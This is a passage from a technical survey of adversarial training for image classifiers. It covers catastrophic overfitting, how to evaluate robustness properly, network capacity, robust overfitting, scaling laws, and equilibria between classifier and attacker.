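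Another remedy targets the symptom in the cubic example. *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (2024) calls an attacked image abnormal if its loss is lower than that of the clean image, and links the number of such images to the collapse. The method penalises both their number and the change in the network's outputs on them. Lin's thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), includes this work and studies it at $\epsilon = 16/255$. Random-start FGSM collapsed in the ninth epoch at that setting, and Lin reports that suppressing abnormal examples can prevent the collapse.

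Success at 16/255 on one dataset does not guarantee success at 8/255 on another. Teymourian and colleagues used this penalty to train a classifier on PathMNIST, a set of medical images. It had 81.4% clean accuracy but only 1.9% under AutoAttack at $\epsilon = 8/255$. On Tiny-ImageNet, Pan reports 8.7% for a version with added noise, with a standard deviation of 11.7 points, so probably only some of the runs collapsed.

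### Weight drift

Pan attributes the collapse to a drift in the weights that barely affects the training loss. As evidence, Pan compares the current weights with their exponential moving average, a slowly changing average over recent training steps. In ordinary FGSM training, the network with averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy against PGD, while the network with current weights collapsed.

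Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones and recomputed the FGSM attack at each point. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% along the whole path, while robustness fell by between 69% and 77%. If the loss is nearly flat in that direction, gradient descent does little to bring the weights back.

This suggests resetting the weights to their average whenever validation robustness falls more than 8 points below its best. Pan tested the reset with a stronger one-step method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. The method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without the reset and in none of four with it. With the reset, accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45% at $\epsilon = 8/255$. Pan acknowledges that four runs are too few to rule out further collapses.

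There are two reasons to doubt that the loss is insensitive to the change. The first is label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct label a probability of roughly 0.6 instead of 1. With the setting used here, the loss cannot fall below about 1.4, and guessing gives 2.3, so a change of 7.5% is a noticeable part of the available range.

Second, the reset did not rescue ordinary FGSM training, which finished at 38.3%. Pan says the drift there has a persistent bias, which eventually shifts the average too. Such a bias is hard to reconcile with weights that merely wander, and fits better with the older account, in which training on the FGSM loss favours weights that weaken the attack.

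### A backdoor-like shortcut

A backdoored classifier assigns a particular label to any input containing a certain pattern, called a trigger. Zhao and colleagues argue that FGSM perturbations in a collapsing classifier contain a weak trigger for each class, and that the classifier learns to recognise these triggers. This resembles label leaking, since a class-specific pattern reveals the label.

They tested the idea by keeping a running average of the perturbation signs for each class and adding a loss term that pushes new perturbations away from that average. With this term, random-start FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 16/255$ ended with 21.0% accuracy against 50-step PGD instead of 0%.

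The result is consistent with triggers causing the collapse but does not prove it, because the extra term might also help by changing the perturbations in some other way. After the collapse, the main patterns in the perturbations no longer separated the classes, and Zhao and colleagues say that triggers contributed only marginally for one of the training methods. In a thesis, Lin had already proposed a similar explanation, that classifiers form "pseudo-robust shortcuts", and had perturbed the weights to disrupt them.

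Zhao and colleagues also found that collapsed networks have some weights that are unusually large compared with the average in their layer. Penalizing these outliers prevented collapse in all three runs at 16/255. Pan, by contrast, found that the damage was spread through the network. Restoring the groups of weights that had changed most raised validation robustness only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. The findings are compatible if the outliers are scattered across many layers. However, the experiments used different perturbation sizes, and neither group tested the other's explanation.

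### Curvature and the SORA method

In *SORA*, which presents a training method of the same name, Teymourian and colleagues began by testing a collapsed classifier with FGSM steps of different sizes. The classifier had been trained at $\epsilon = 8/255$ and did well against steps of 6/255, but its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255. They call this epsilon overfitting. Training always used the same step size, so it lowered the loss at that distance without lowering it at shorter ones.

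SORA chooses the step size from the curvature of the loss. Let $g$ be the gradient where the attack starts, $p$ its sign and $g'$ the gradient after a step of size $\alpha$. Training already computes most of what is needed for $g'$ when it updates the weights, so the extra cost is negligible. If the loss is quadratic and curves downwards in the direction $p$, the best step in that direction is

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1 - p \cdot g'/\|g\|_1}.$$

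In the cubic example, $g = 0.1$ and a step of 1 gives $g' = -2.9$, so $\alpha^*$ is 1/30. The loss there is just above 1, so the attack is no longer counterproductive, but it is still far from the maximum on the other side. SORA starts from a random point, so it may reach that side. It also replaces the numerator with a constant, caps the result at a fixed maximum, uses it for the next batch, and draws the step for each pixel at random between 0 and $\alpha^*$.

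On PathMNIST at $\epsilon = 8/255$, SORA reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.9% for N-FGSM. Removing the adaptive step size reduced accuracy against 10-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random draws reduced it only to 45.4%. On CIFAR-10, however, the step size stayed at its maximum for almost all of training, so adapting it could not have contributed much.

Teymourian et al. and Pan both found that previously aligned gradient directions began to diverge before robustness fell. The cosine between $g$ and $g'$ started to drop about 50 batches before accuracy against FGSM visibly separated from accuracy against PGD. This also fits the 2020 finding that the loss becomes strongly non-linear around the images.

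Teymourian and colleagues treat the collapse as affecting every image at once, which is part of their case for using one step size for a whole batch. But Pan found that 16% of the initially robust images became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. Images that the classifier had separated least clearly from other classes tended to become vulnerable first, and a second training run produced a similar order. A collapse that starts with these images could still eventually reach nearly all of them.

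### Why the test attack must differ from the training attack

A collapsed classifier can look better than a robust one if the attack used to test it is too weak. Zhao and colleagues trained the two CIFAR-10 classifiers in the next table at $\epsilon = 16/255$, using a one-step attack that starts from earlier perturbations. One collapsed, and the other was trained with the penalty on outlying weights.

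| Test | Collapsed classifier | Classifier with weight penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 82.4% | 65.3% |
| FGSM | 71.2% | 46.2% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 13.1% | 40.1% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 3.1% | 32.7% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.9% | 28.1% |
| AutoAttack | 0.0% | 22.2% |

Accuracy against FGSM ranks the classifiers in the wrong order. Ten-step PGD corrects the order but still makes the collapsed classifier look somewhat robust. PGD with fewer steps may not reveal the collapse. In Pan's experiments, accuracy against three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD defeated the same network.

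A weak attack can overstate robustness partly because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks exponentially as the correct label's score pulls ahead of the others. A short attack can then stall even when the decision boundary lies within the allowed perturbation. More steps and restarts help, but they still follow the misleading gradients of the same loss. Two of Pan's collapsed classifiers kept about 25% accuracy against 50-step PGD but fell below 8% under AutoAttack.

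A thorough test therefore needs different kinds of attack as well as longer ones. Carlini and Wagner's attack uses a different loss. AutoAttack includes Square, which searches without gradients and so is not affected by gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues recommend testing perturbations computed on other networks as well, a method that exposed the false robustness of their Inception classifier. If gradient-free or transferred attacks succeed where gradient attacks on the classifier itself fail, its gradients are probably masked. Pan found that the gradient-free part of AutoAttack added almost nothing in networks without masked gradients.

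The test images must also be new. One of Pan's classifiers had 59.2% accuracy against PGD on the validation images but only 25.6% on the test images, apparently because it had memorised the validation data.

### Two adversaries that are easy to satisfy

A limited discriminator can also fail to detect a poor solution, such as a generator that repeats a finite list of images, but no other discriminator of the permitted size can do much better. With a collapsed classifier, the permitted set contains a damaging perturbation that FGSM misses and a better search at the same $\epsilon$ finds.

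The generator can change its samples but not the discriminator's parameters. FGSM, however, has no parameters of its own and computes each perturbation from the classifier's gradient, so updating the classifier also changes the attack and can disable it.

Unlike a generator that has fully fooled its discriminator, a collapsed classifier still gets a gradient, because it can learn from the harmlessly perturbed images as it would from ordinary ones. Its training loss and clean accuracy can keep improving, so neither measure shows that the attacker has stopped working.

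PGD also depends on the classifier's gradient, however many steps it takes. More steps do make the attack harder to disable, because the gradient has to be misleading at each new point along PGD's path instead of only at the first. Perturbations from fixed networks don't depend on the classifier's gradient at all, but they cannot adapt to its remaining weaknesses.

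## How much capacity the classifier needs against a strong attacker

Training against a strong attack helps little if the classifier cannot fit the images the attack produces. Mądry and colleagues point out that, for a fixed perturbation set, the lowest worst-case loss achievable with any parameters depends entirely on the classifier's architecture.

A robust classifier has to give the same label to every point in a region around each image, which can require a more complicated boundary than separating the images themselves. Suppose two points labelled +1 lie at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and a point labelled −1 lies at (2, −1). The horizontal line at height −½ separates them, even if the attacker can move each coordinate by 0.4. At $\epsilon = 0.75$ the squares around the three points still don't overlap, but no straight line separates them, so a robust classifier must be nonlinear. The positive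 squares contain (0, −0.75) and (4, −0.75), and any line with both of these points on its positive side also has their midpoint, (2, −0.75), on that side, but the midpoint is in the negative square.

### Doubling the size of a small network

The smallest MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a hidden layer of 64 units. They repeatedly doubled all three numbers and trained each size on clean images, FGSM examples and PGD examples, with $\epsilon = 0.3$. Four doublings give 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 hidden units, the size of the network in their main MNIST results.

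Mądry and colleagues also explain why the smallest networks gave every image the same label after PGD training, although they could learn to classify clean digits. A network with too little capacity has to sacrifice clean accuracy to get any robustness. No perturbation can change a constant output, so a network that gives all ten digits equal probability has a loss of $\log 10$, about 2.3, under any attack. Training therefore favors this useless classifier over any with a higher worst-case loss.

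Larger networks had lower loss against PGD. They also resisted one-step attacks better when trained only on clean images, especially at small $\epsilon$. But size did not make up for a weak training attack, since networks trained on FGSM examples at large $\epsilon$ had no robustness to PGD.

On CIFAR-10, they compared a standard residual network with a version whose layers were ten times as wide. The wide version reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training. After PGD training, their reported network had 87.3% clean accuracy and the 45.8% robust accuracy given earlier. They expected still larger networks to do better.

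### What theory guarantees for wide networks

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, prove that a wide enough network reaches a low loss against the attack it trains with. Let $L_A(W)$ be the average training loss on the perturbed images that an attack $A$ returns for weights $W$, and let $L_*(W)$ be the average worst-case loss. The main theorem concerns ReLU networks with $H$ layers. After each gradient step, the algorithm projects the weights back into a small region $B(R)$ around their random starting values, where $R$ sets the size of the region. For any tolerance $\tau$, with high probability,

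$$\min_{t} L_A(W_t) \le \min_{W \in B(R)} L_*(W) + \tau$$

after a number of steps of order $R^2H^2/\tau^2$. The width must be at least of order $R^9H^{16}/\tau^7$ and at least of order $d^2$, where $d$ is the number of values in an input.

The attack can be any rule that returns an allowed perturbation, even if its output changes abruptly with the weights. Near its starting weights, a very wide network is almost linear in those weights, so its loss on fixed inputs is almost convex. Let $W_*$ be the most robust weights in this region, and let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss at $W_t$ on the images the attack returns at step $t$. By convexity, the loss of $W_t$ on those images exceeds that of $W_*$ by at most about $g_t \cdot (W_t - W_*)$. A standard result in online learning shows that gradient descent keeps the average of these products small even if the images change at every step. Since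 every image is an allowed perturbation, the loss of $W_*$ on them is at most its worst-case loss, $L_*(W_*)$.

This argument doesn't require each step to lower the worst-case loss, so it avoids the problem with descent directions that Latorre and colleagues found. However, the left side of the bound measures the loss only against the training attack. If that attack is FGSM, a classifier with catastrophic overfitting can still satisfy it. The bound also covers only the training images.

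The right side is small only if a robust classifier exists close to the starting weights. Gao and colleagues prove that one does for two-layer networks, assuming the neural tangent kernel can represent a robust classifier. They remove this assumption for one activation function, the squared ReLU, but the required width then grows as $1/\tau^{d+1}$. For CIFAR-10 images and $\tau = 0.1$, that is $10^{3073}$ units, ignoring constants. They accept that such results give only qualitative guidance.

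### Fitting balls instead of points

Gao and colleagues also use the VC dimension to compare the capacity needed for ordinary and robust classification. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane it is 3, because lines can produce all eight labellings of three points that form a triangle, but they cannot produce all 16 labellings of any set of four points.

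A class of functions can interpolate a set of points if, for any labels, it contains a function that is correct at every point. It can robustly interpolate them if, for any labels, it contains a function that is correct throughout the ball of radius $\epsilon$ around each point. A four-layer network with on the order of $n$ parameters can interpolate every set of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions whose pairwise Euclidean distances exceed $2\epsilon$, and its VC dimension is at most of order $n \log n$. Gao and colleagues prove that any class that can robustly interpolate every such set has a VC dimension of at least order $nd$.

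To prove this, they construct about $nd/2$ points that the class must be able to label in every way:

- They place $n/2$ centres along a line, $6\epsilon$ apart, and put $d$ points around each centre, one a tiny distance along each coordinate axis.
- For any labels, a flat surface through the centre separates the positive points in a cluster from the negative ones. Because the points are so close together, a ball of radius $\epsilon$ on one side can cover all the positive points and another ball on the other side can cover all the negative ones.
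- Two balls for each of $n/2$ clusters make $n$ balls, none of which overlap. A class capable of robust interpolation contains a function that labels all these balls correctly, and this function also labels every point inside them.

CIFAR-10 has $n = 50{,}000$ training images of $d = 3{,}072$ numbers each. Then $nd$ is about 154 million and $n \log n$ is about 541,000, a ratio of 284. Both expressions omit constants, so this does not mean that a robust classifier needs 284 times the capacity. (The construction does give an explicit lower bound of $nd/2$, about 77 million, but the constant in the upper bound is still missing.)

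A network with $P$ parameters and $H$ layers can have a VC dimension of order $HP \log P$, so a deep network can reach a VC dimension of 77 million with far fewer than 77 million parameters. The theorem also requires the class to handle every arrangement of points and every labelling. Real photographs are more regular, so a network could fit CIFAR-10 robustly without being able to fit the clusters in the proof.

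### Large perturbations at the start of training

A small network can also fail when robust weights exist but training never finds them. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates how the attack changes the loss with a single parameter $\theta$, an input $x = 1$ and the loss $\log(1 + e^{\theta x})$. The loss falls as $\theta$ becomes more negative. If the attacker can move $x$ by $\epsilon$, the slope just below $\theta = 0$ is $(1 - \epsilon)/2$, which is 0.5 without an attack, 0.2 at $\epsilon = 0.6$ and 0.05 at $\epsilon = 0.9$. Above $\epsilon = 1$, the slope changes sign and the best choice is $\theta = 0$, as in the earlier linear example.

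Networks usually start with small weights, so a large $\epsilon$ can make their initial gradients small. Liu and colleagues measured this in an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. During the first 2,000 updates, a larger $\epsilon$ gave smaller gradients, and the network moved away from its starting weights more slowly.

ReLU units can make this worse. A unit that outputs zero for every training image passes no gradient back, and adversarial training tends to favour such "dead" units because perturbations do not affect them. If every unit in a layer dies, the classifier's output is constant and the earlier layers stop learning. According to Liu and colleagues, this usually happens in narrow networks at large $\epsilon$.

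Liu and colleagues argue that small networks often have robust solutions that training at a constant $\epsilon$ fails to find, which offers another explanation for the small MNIST networks that predicted only one class. They also point out that pruning a large robust network can produce a small robust one. Training may therefore need more capacity than the finished classifier does.

Late in training, a large $\epsilon$ has the opposite effect on the gradient. Under smoothness assumptions, Liu and colleagues prove that the gradients of the worst-case loss at two settings $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ differ by at most

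$$L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\| + 2\epsilon L_{\theta x},$$

where $L_{\theta\theta}$ and $L_{\theta x}$ limit how fast the parameter gradient changes with the parameters and with the input. The second term remains however close the two settings are, because the worst perturbation can switch abruptly between them. In the one-parameter example, the slope jumps by $\epsilon$ at $\theta = 0$. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, gradients at the end of training were almost zero without an attack and grew with $\epsilon$.

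### Gradually strengthening the attack

Liu and colleagues propose warming up $\epsilon$. In the linear version, its value at epoch $t$ is

$$\epsilon(t) = \epsilon_{\min} + (\epsilon_{\max} - \epsilon_{\min})\frac{t}{T},$$

clipped to between 0 and the target, where $T$ is the length of the warm-up. A cosine version follows a smoother curve. On MNIST, with a target of 0.4, both versions worked over a wider range of learning rates than a constant $\epsilon$. The cosine version also lowered the error under Square, the gradient-free attack, from 19.6% to 16.8%.

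The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller. For the 18-layer network, linear warm-up lowered the error under a 100-step attack with adaptive step sizes from 57.3% to 55.7%. Restarting the learning rate twice and combining the predictions of three saved networks lowered it to 50.3% with a constant $\epsilon$. Most of the improvement in the best CIFAR-10 results therefore did not come from the warm-up.

Warming up $\epsilon$ is a form of curriculum adversarial training, in which the attack gets stronger on a schedule. Friendly adversarial training instead adjusts the attack to each image. It keeps the perturbation set fixed but stops PGD soon after the classifier first misclassifies the image. This may take only a step or two early in training, and PGD runs longer as the classifier improves. Friendly training needs no schedule, but because it avoids the worst perturbations, a low training loss is weaker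 evidence of a low worst-case loss.

*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites later tests of methods that start with a weak attack and build up to the standard strength. These methods hardly improved accuracy under AutoAttack. The same criticism applies to the dynamic adversarial training of 2019. Starting with a weak attack may still help where an attack of constant strength stalls training, as with narrow networks or a very large $\epsilon$.

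### Robust overfitting

A classifier can also fit its attacked training images too well. In robust overfitting, which Leslie Rice and colleagues described in 2020, accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but falls on new ones. It affects networks trained against multi-step PGD, unlike catastrophic overfitting.

Wang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with $\epsilon = 8/255$. An 18-layer network's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47.5% at its best checkpoint to 42.3% at the end of training, while its clean accuracy rose from 81.6% to 84.7%. The AutoAttack accuracy of a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, fell slightly more, from 51.9% to 45.9%, but was still higher than the 18-layer network's.

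The decline began when the learning rate was cut, a routine step late in training. Robustness stayed roughly level to the end if the rate was never cut. Cutting it at any of several epochs led immediately to overfitting. Wang and colleagues think the cut upsets the balance between the attacker and the trainer (the algorithm that updates the classifier). In their account, smaller steps let the trainer fit fine details around individual images, which makes it too strong for the attacker.

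Their explanation relies on non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label but that a small perturbation can change. Suppose the attacker adds a faint dog-like texture to a picture of a cat. Before the cut, the classifier often gets such pictures wrong. Afterwards it memorises the altered picture as a cat, and may wrongly learn that the dog-like texture indicates a cat. An attacker can then make the classifier label a new picture of a dog as a cat by adding more dog-like texture, which is easier than adding the features of another class.

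To check one of several consequences of this account, Wang and colleagues took attacked training images that the classifier got wrong at epoch 60 and tested versions from epoch 150 onwards on them. These later versions classified most of the images correctly if the learning rate had been cut, but fewer than 25% if it had not.

The account also predicts that errors will reverse direction. If attacks on training images often made the classifier mistake cats for dogs before the cut, attacks on test images should make it mistake more dogs for cats afterwards. The correlation between these two kinds of error rose steadily after the cut and stayed near zero without one. This is stronger evidence for the account than the fall in test accuracy, because memorisation alone would not obviously reverse the errors.

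Larger cuts in the learning rate caused more overfitting. When Wang and colleagues strengthened the attacker by raising the training $\epsilon$ from 0 to 20/255, overfitting increased until $\epsilon$ reached about 10/255 and then decreased. They suggest that a weak attack adds few non-robust features, while a very strong one adds features that are too hard to memorise.

Their remedy, ReBAT, limits the trainer in two ways. It cuts the learning rate by a smaller factor, and it adds a term to the loss:

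$$L(\theta, x_{\text{adv}}, y) + \lambda\, \text{KL}\big(f_\theta(x_{\text{adv}}) \,\|\, f_\varphi(x_{\text{adv}})\big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ gives the network's predicted probabilities, and $f_\varphi$ those of a copy whose weights $\varphi$ are a moving average of $\theta$. The term penalises predictions that differ from those of the averaged network. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training method | 18-layer network, best | 18-layer network, final | WideResNet, best | WideResNet, final |
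|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 47.5% | 42.3% | 51.9% | 45.9% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 49.9% | 43.8% | 52.7% | 46.3% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 50.1% | 49.9% | 53.3% | 53.4% |
| ReBAT | 51.1% | 51.2% | 54.8% | 54.8% |

ReBAT removed the decline, but adversarial weight perturbation, an earlier method that trains the network to tolerate small changes to its weights, had already nearly removed it. Both methods restrict how closely the trainer can fit the data, so their success is consistent with the idea of a balance but doesn't confirm the details about non-robust features. A second version, ReBAT++, also raises the training $\epsilon$ after the cut. On the 18-layer network, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack by less than half a point and lowered clean accuracy by about three points.

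### When adversarial training hurts robust accuracy

With very little data, adversarial training can produce a less robust classifier than ordinary training. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) proves this for a linear classifier with more weights than training examples. The first coordinate of each input is $r/2$ or $-r/2$ and determines the label. The other $d - 1$ coordinates are noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The attacker can only shift the first coordinate, by less than $r/2$, so a classifier that uses only that coordinate is always right.

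Training finds the direction with the largest margin on $n$ attacked examples. The resulting error under attack is

$$\Phi\Big(-\frac{r/2 - \epsilon_{\text{train}}}{\varphi}\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\varphi$ is a positive random quantity that does not depend on $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$. The error therefore always increases with the strength of the training attack. With $\sigma = 1$, $\varphi$ is roughly $\sqrt{d/n}/(r/2 - \epsilon_{\text{test}})$. For $d = 1{,}000$, $n = 50$, $r = 12$ and a test attack of 4.5, the error is about 2% after ordinary training and about 31% after training against the same attack.

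With so few examples, some combination of the noise coordinates also separates the training set. The attack shrinks the useful coordinate from 6 to 1.5 but doesn't change the noise coordinates, so the classifier relies more on them. This makes it less sensitive to the attack, but it makes many more mistakes even when there is no attack.

Clarysse and colleagues found the same reversal on small subsets of CIFAR-10 when the attacker placed a 2-by-2 black mask on each image. With more images, adversarial training helped as usual. Their claim covers only attacks that directly remove information about the class, such as masks or motion blur, not the usual imperceptible perturbations.

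### Model size, data and compute

As of mid-2026, the best robust accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 8/255$ was 73.71%. The network that achieved it, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), has 93.68% clean accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first, and the 98 CIFAR-10 networks that *VanillaBench* (2026) took from the leaderboard for this setting in July all date from 2024 or earlier.

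The second-ranked model is the same network with an added step that sparsifies its internal features. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to the extra step, so RobustBench ranks it by the lower figure.

The record network used a very large architecture, 300 million artificial training images and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. To separate these factors, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million images from generators of varying quality. They fitted the loss with

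$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of images. Enlarging the network reduces only the first term, and adding data reduces only the second. $E$ is the loss that remains however large both become. $B$ and $E$ also depend on the quality of the images, which Bartoldson and colleagues measured by FID.

The best way to split compute between a larger network and more images depends on data quality. With one of the better generators, the best network size grew as compute to the power 0.56 and the best number of images as compute to the power 0.43. With ten times the compute, the network should therefore be about 3.6 times as large and trained on about 2.7 times as many images. With the worst generator, the exponents were 0.73 and 0.27, so more of any extra compute should go towards the network, because extra images help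 less.

Earlier record-setting methods had used networks too large for their training compute. With the same compute, Bartoldson and colleagues beat the previous best method by about one point using a network a third of the size. The full gain of about three points took more compute.

Almost all the training runs behind this formula used each image only once, whereas Wang and colleagues trained on a small dataset for 200 epochs. A network that sees each image only once has much less opportunity to memorise attacked images, which may be why larger networks could keep improving without the restrictions that ReBAT imposes.

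Work on certified robustness, where a proof rules out every damaging perturbation in the set, found similar limits. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), training for longer on a fixed dataset gave smaller and smaller gains. Adding generated images also stopped helping much if the network stayed the same size.

Evidence on size alone is weaker. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared many image models and found that the attack success rate fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. But the attacks were random perturbations, masks and image corruptions, which don't follow the classifier's gradient as PGD does, so the trend may not hold for PGD.

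*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that larger language models aren't reliably more robust without safety training. In adversarial training, larger models learned from fewer examples but used compute less efficiently. When attacker and defender both doubled their compute, attacks succeeded more often.

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. People also scored about 90% on attacked images in their small study, because the attack had changed roughly a tenth of the images so much that the original label no longer fitted. The researchers estimate that matching people would take about $10^{30}$ operations with current methods, roughly a billion times the compute used to set the record. This estimate extrapolates far beyond any network they trained, so the figure is very uncertain, but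 it suggests that better training algorithms and architectures matter more than further scaling.

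## Whether the game between classifier and attacker has an equilibrium

Whether the game between classifier and attacker has an equilibrium also depends on which classifiers are available. In a simple example, there is a single input at 0 with label −1. The attacker has to move it to −1 or to 1, and only two classifiers are available, each of which errs on one side. The table gives the error for each pair of choices.

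| | Attacker moves left | Attacker moves right |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that errs on the left | 1 | 0 |
| Classifier that errs on the right | 0 | 1 |

If the classifier goes first, the attacker moves the input to the side where that classifier fails, and the error is 1. If the attacker goes first, the error is 0. At a pure equilibrium both orders of play would give the same error, so this game has no pure equilibrium. If each player tosses a fair coin, the expected error is ½ and neither can change it by switching strategy, so these mixed strategies are an equilibrium.

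If we add a classifier that is correct on both sides, it forms a pure equilibrium with any attack. The error is 0, the attacker cannot raise it, and no classifier can lower it.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a fuller example. Half the data have label −1 and lie at 0. The other half have label +1 and lie at −1 or 1 with equal probability. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. One classifier predicts +1 only to the left of −½, and the other predicts +1 only to the right of ½. Each has an error rate of ¼ on clean data and 1 under attack. Choosing between them with a fair coin lowers the error rate under attack to ¾, because the attack on inputs at 0 then works only half the time.

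A classifier that always answers −1 does better still, with an error of ½. No classifier can beat that, because the attacker can move every input to 0, where the two labels are equally common. Randomising helps in this example only because this constant classifier is not on the list.

### An attacker that avoids needless moves

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) studies a much larger set of classifiers, in which a classifier can be the sign of any continuous function. Each class has data throughout the input space, and the attacker can move each input by up to $\epsilon$.

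This game can have a pure equilibrium. Suppose two equally common classes follow normal distributions with the same variance, centred at −2 and 2, and $\epsilon$ is 1. The attacker shifts the centres to −1 and 1. The best boundary is still at 0, and no other attack causes more errors there. Pinot and colleagues call this equilibrium trivial, because the attacker moves even the inputs that are already misclassified or too far from the boundary to cross it.

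Pinot and colleagues then add a small penalty for the attacker, either for each input it moves or for the distance it moves them. The best attack now moves only correctly classified inputs that can reach the other side of the boundary. In the strip within $\epsilon$ of the boundary on the positive side, all the positive inputs have moved across, but the negative ones remain because the classifier already mislabels them. The classifier should therefore label the strip negative, which moves the boundary, so the old attack is no longer the best one. They prove that no pure equilibrium exists with either penalty.

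The result depends on the attacker preferring to avoid useless moves. It also does not determine whether some deterministic classifier has the lowest worst-case error, since a Stackelberg solution can exist without a Nash equilibrium.

Pinot and colleagues also argue that, for any deterministic classifier, some mixture of classifiers outperforms it. Their randomised classifier had 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a version of PGD adapted to it, compared with 42% for adversarial training. But *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) reports a stronger attack that broke this defence, and concludes that earlier attacks had made such mixtures look more robust than they were.

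### Equilibria in mixed strategies

The advantage of moving second disappears if both players can randomise. Let $\mu$ be a probability distribution over classifiers $\theta$. Let $Q$ be a distribution of attacked data, which the attacker can produce by moving each input by at most $\epsilon$, at random if necessary. Theorem 1 of Meunier and colleagues states that

$$\inf_\mu \max_Q \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \mu,\,(x,y) \sim Q}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big] = \max_Q \inf_\mu \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \mu,\,(x,y) \sim Q}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big].$$

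The theorem allows any data distribution, but the loss must lie between 0 and some fixed bound. The loss may jump as the input changes, but it must take the higher value at the jump. The classification error of a continuous network satisfies both conditions if a tie counts as a mistake. Cross-entropy has no upper bound in general, so the theorem covers it only with extra restrictions.

The proof relies on the expected loss being linear in $\mu$ and in $Q$, and on the set of possible $Q$ being convex and compact. An optimal attack always exists, but an optimal mixture of classifiers may not, so the theorem guarantees only an approximate equilibrium, to any desired accuracy. An exact equilibrium exists if the number of classifiers is finite, or if the parameters lie in a compact set and the loss is lower semicontinuous in them, meaning it cannot drop suddenly when the parameters move slightly.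 Classification error can drop this way, because a tiny change in the parameters may turn a tie into a correct answer.

Against a fixed classifier or mixture, the attacker gains nothing by randomising, since it can choose a single worst perturbation for each input. It needs randomness only when it must commit to a strategy before seeing the classifier, which is the setting of Adversarial Example Games, in the next section.

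A classifier doesn't always need to randomise. If the loss is convex in the parameters and the parameter set is convex, a single classifier with the average parameters does at least as well as a random mixture of classifiers. This argument doesn't cover deep networks, whose loss is not convex in the parameters. Meunier and colleagues show that an optimal deterministic classifier exists when the classes are far enough apart, but they leave open exactly when randomising is necessary.

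One method for finding a good mixture fixes $L$ classifiers and adjusts only the probability of choosing each one. The worst-case error is convex in these probabilities. If the attack always finds the worst perturbation, $T$ steps of a subgradient method reach an error within $2\sqrt{L/T}$ of the best mixture's. With four classifiers, 1,600 steps are enough to get within 0.1. The assumption about the attack is strong because finding the worst perturbation for a mixture is usually NP-hard.

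They tested this with ten random linear classifiers on points in a plane, where one class lay between two clusters of the other. The best mixture beat the best single classifier once $\epsilon$ exceeded 2. On CIFAR-10, they trained mixtures of up to four ResNet-18 networks, attacking the whole mixture at each step. At $\epsilon = 8/255$, robust accuracy was a little over one percentage point higher than with a single adversarially trained network. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. Each result is the better of two runs, and the test used a gradient attack adapted to mixtures, so this small gain should be treated with the same caution as the result of Pinot and colleagues.

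### When a secret random choice helps

Suppose a classifier uses network $k$ with probability $\lambda_k$, and let $L_k$ be that network's error. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} \sum_k \lambda_k L_k(x + \delta, y)\Big] \le \sum_k \lambda_k\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L_k(x + \delta, y)\Big].$$

The left side is the error when the attacker knows the probabilities but has to act before the network is drawn. The right side is the error when the attacker sees which network was drawn. This second error is an average of the networks' separate worst-case errors, so it is never lower than the best network's worst-case error. Randomising therefore has no benefit against an attacker that sees the draw.

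Keeping the draw secret helps only if different perturbations fool different networks, so the attacker has to choose between them. The difference must also be large enough to make up for including weaker networks in the mixture. Perturbations often transfer from one network to another, as in the ImageNet experiments of Tramèr and colleagues, so mixing separately trained networks may help little.

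Repeated attempts also weaken the protection. In the two-sided game, an attacker who makes five attempts, each against a fresh draw, succeeds at least once about 97% of the time. If the draw stays the same, an attacker whose first attempt fails learns the draw from that failure and succeeds on the second.

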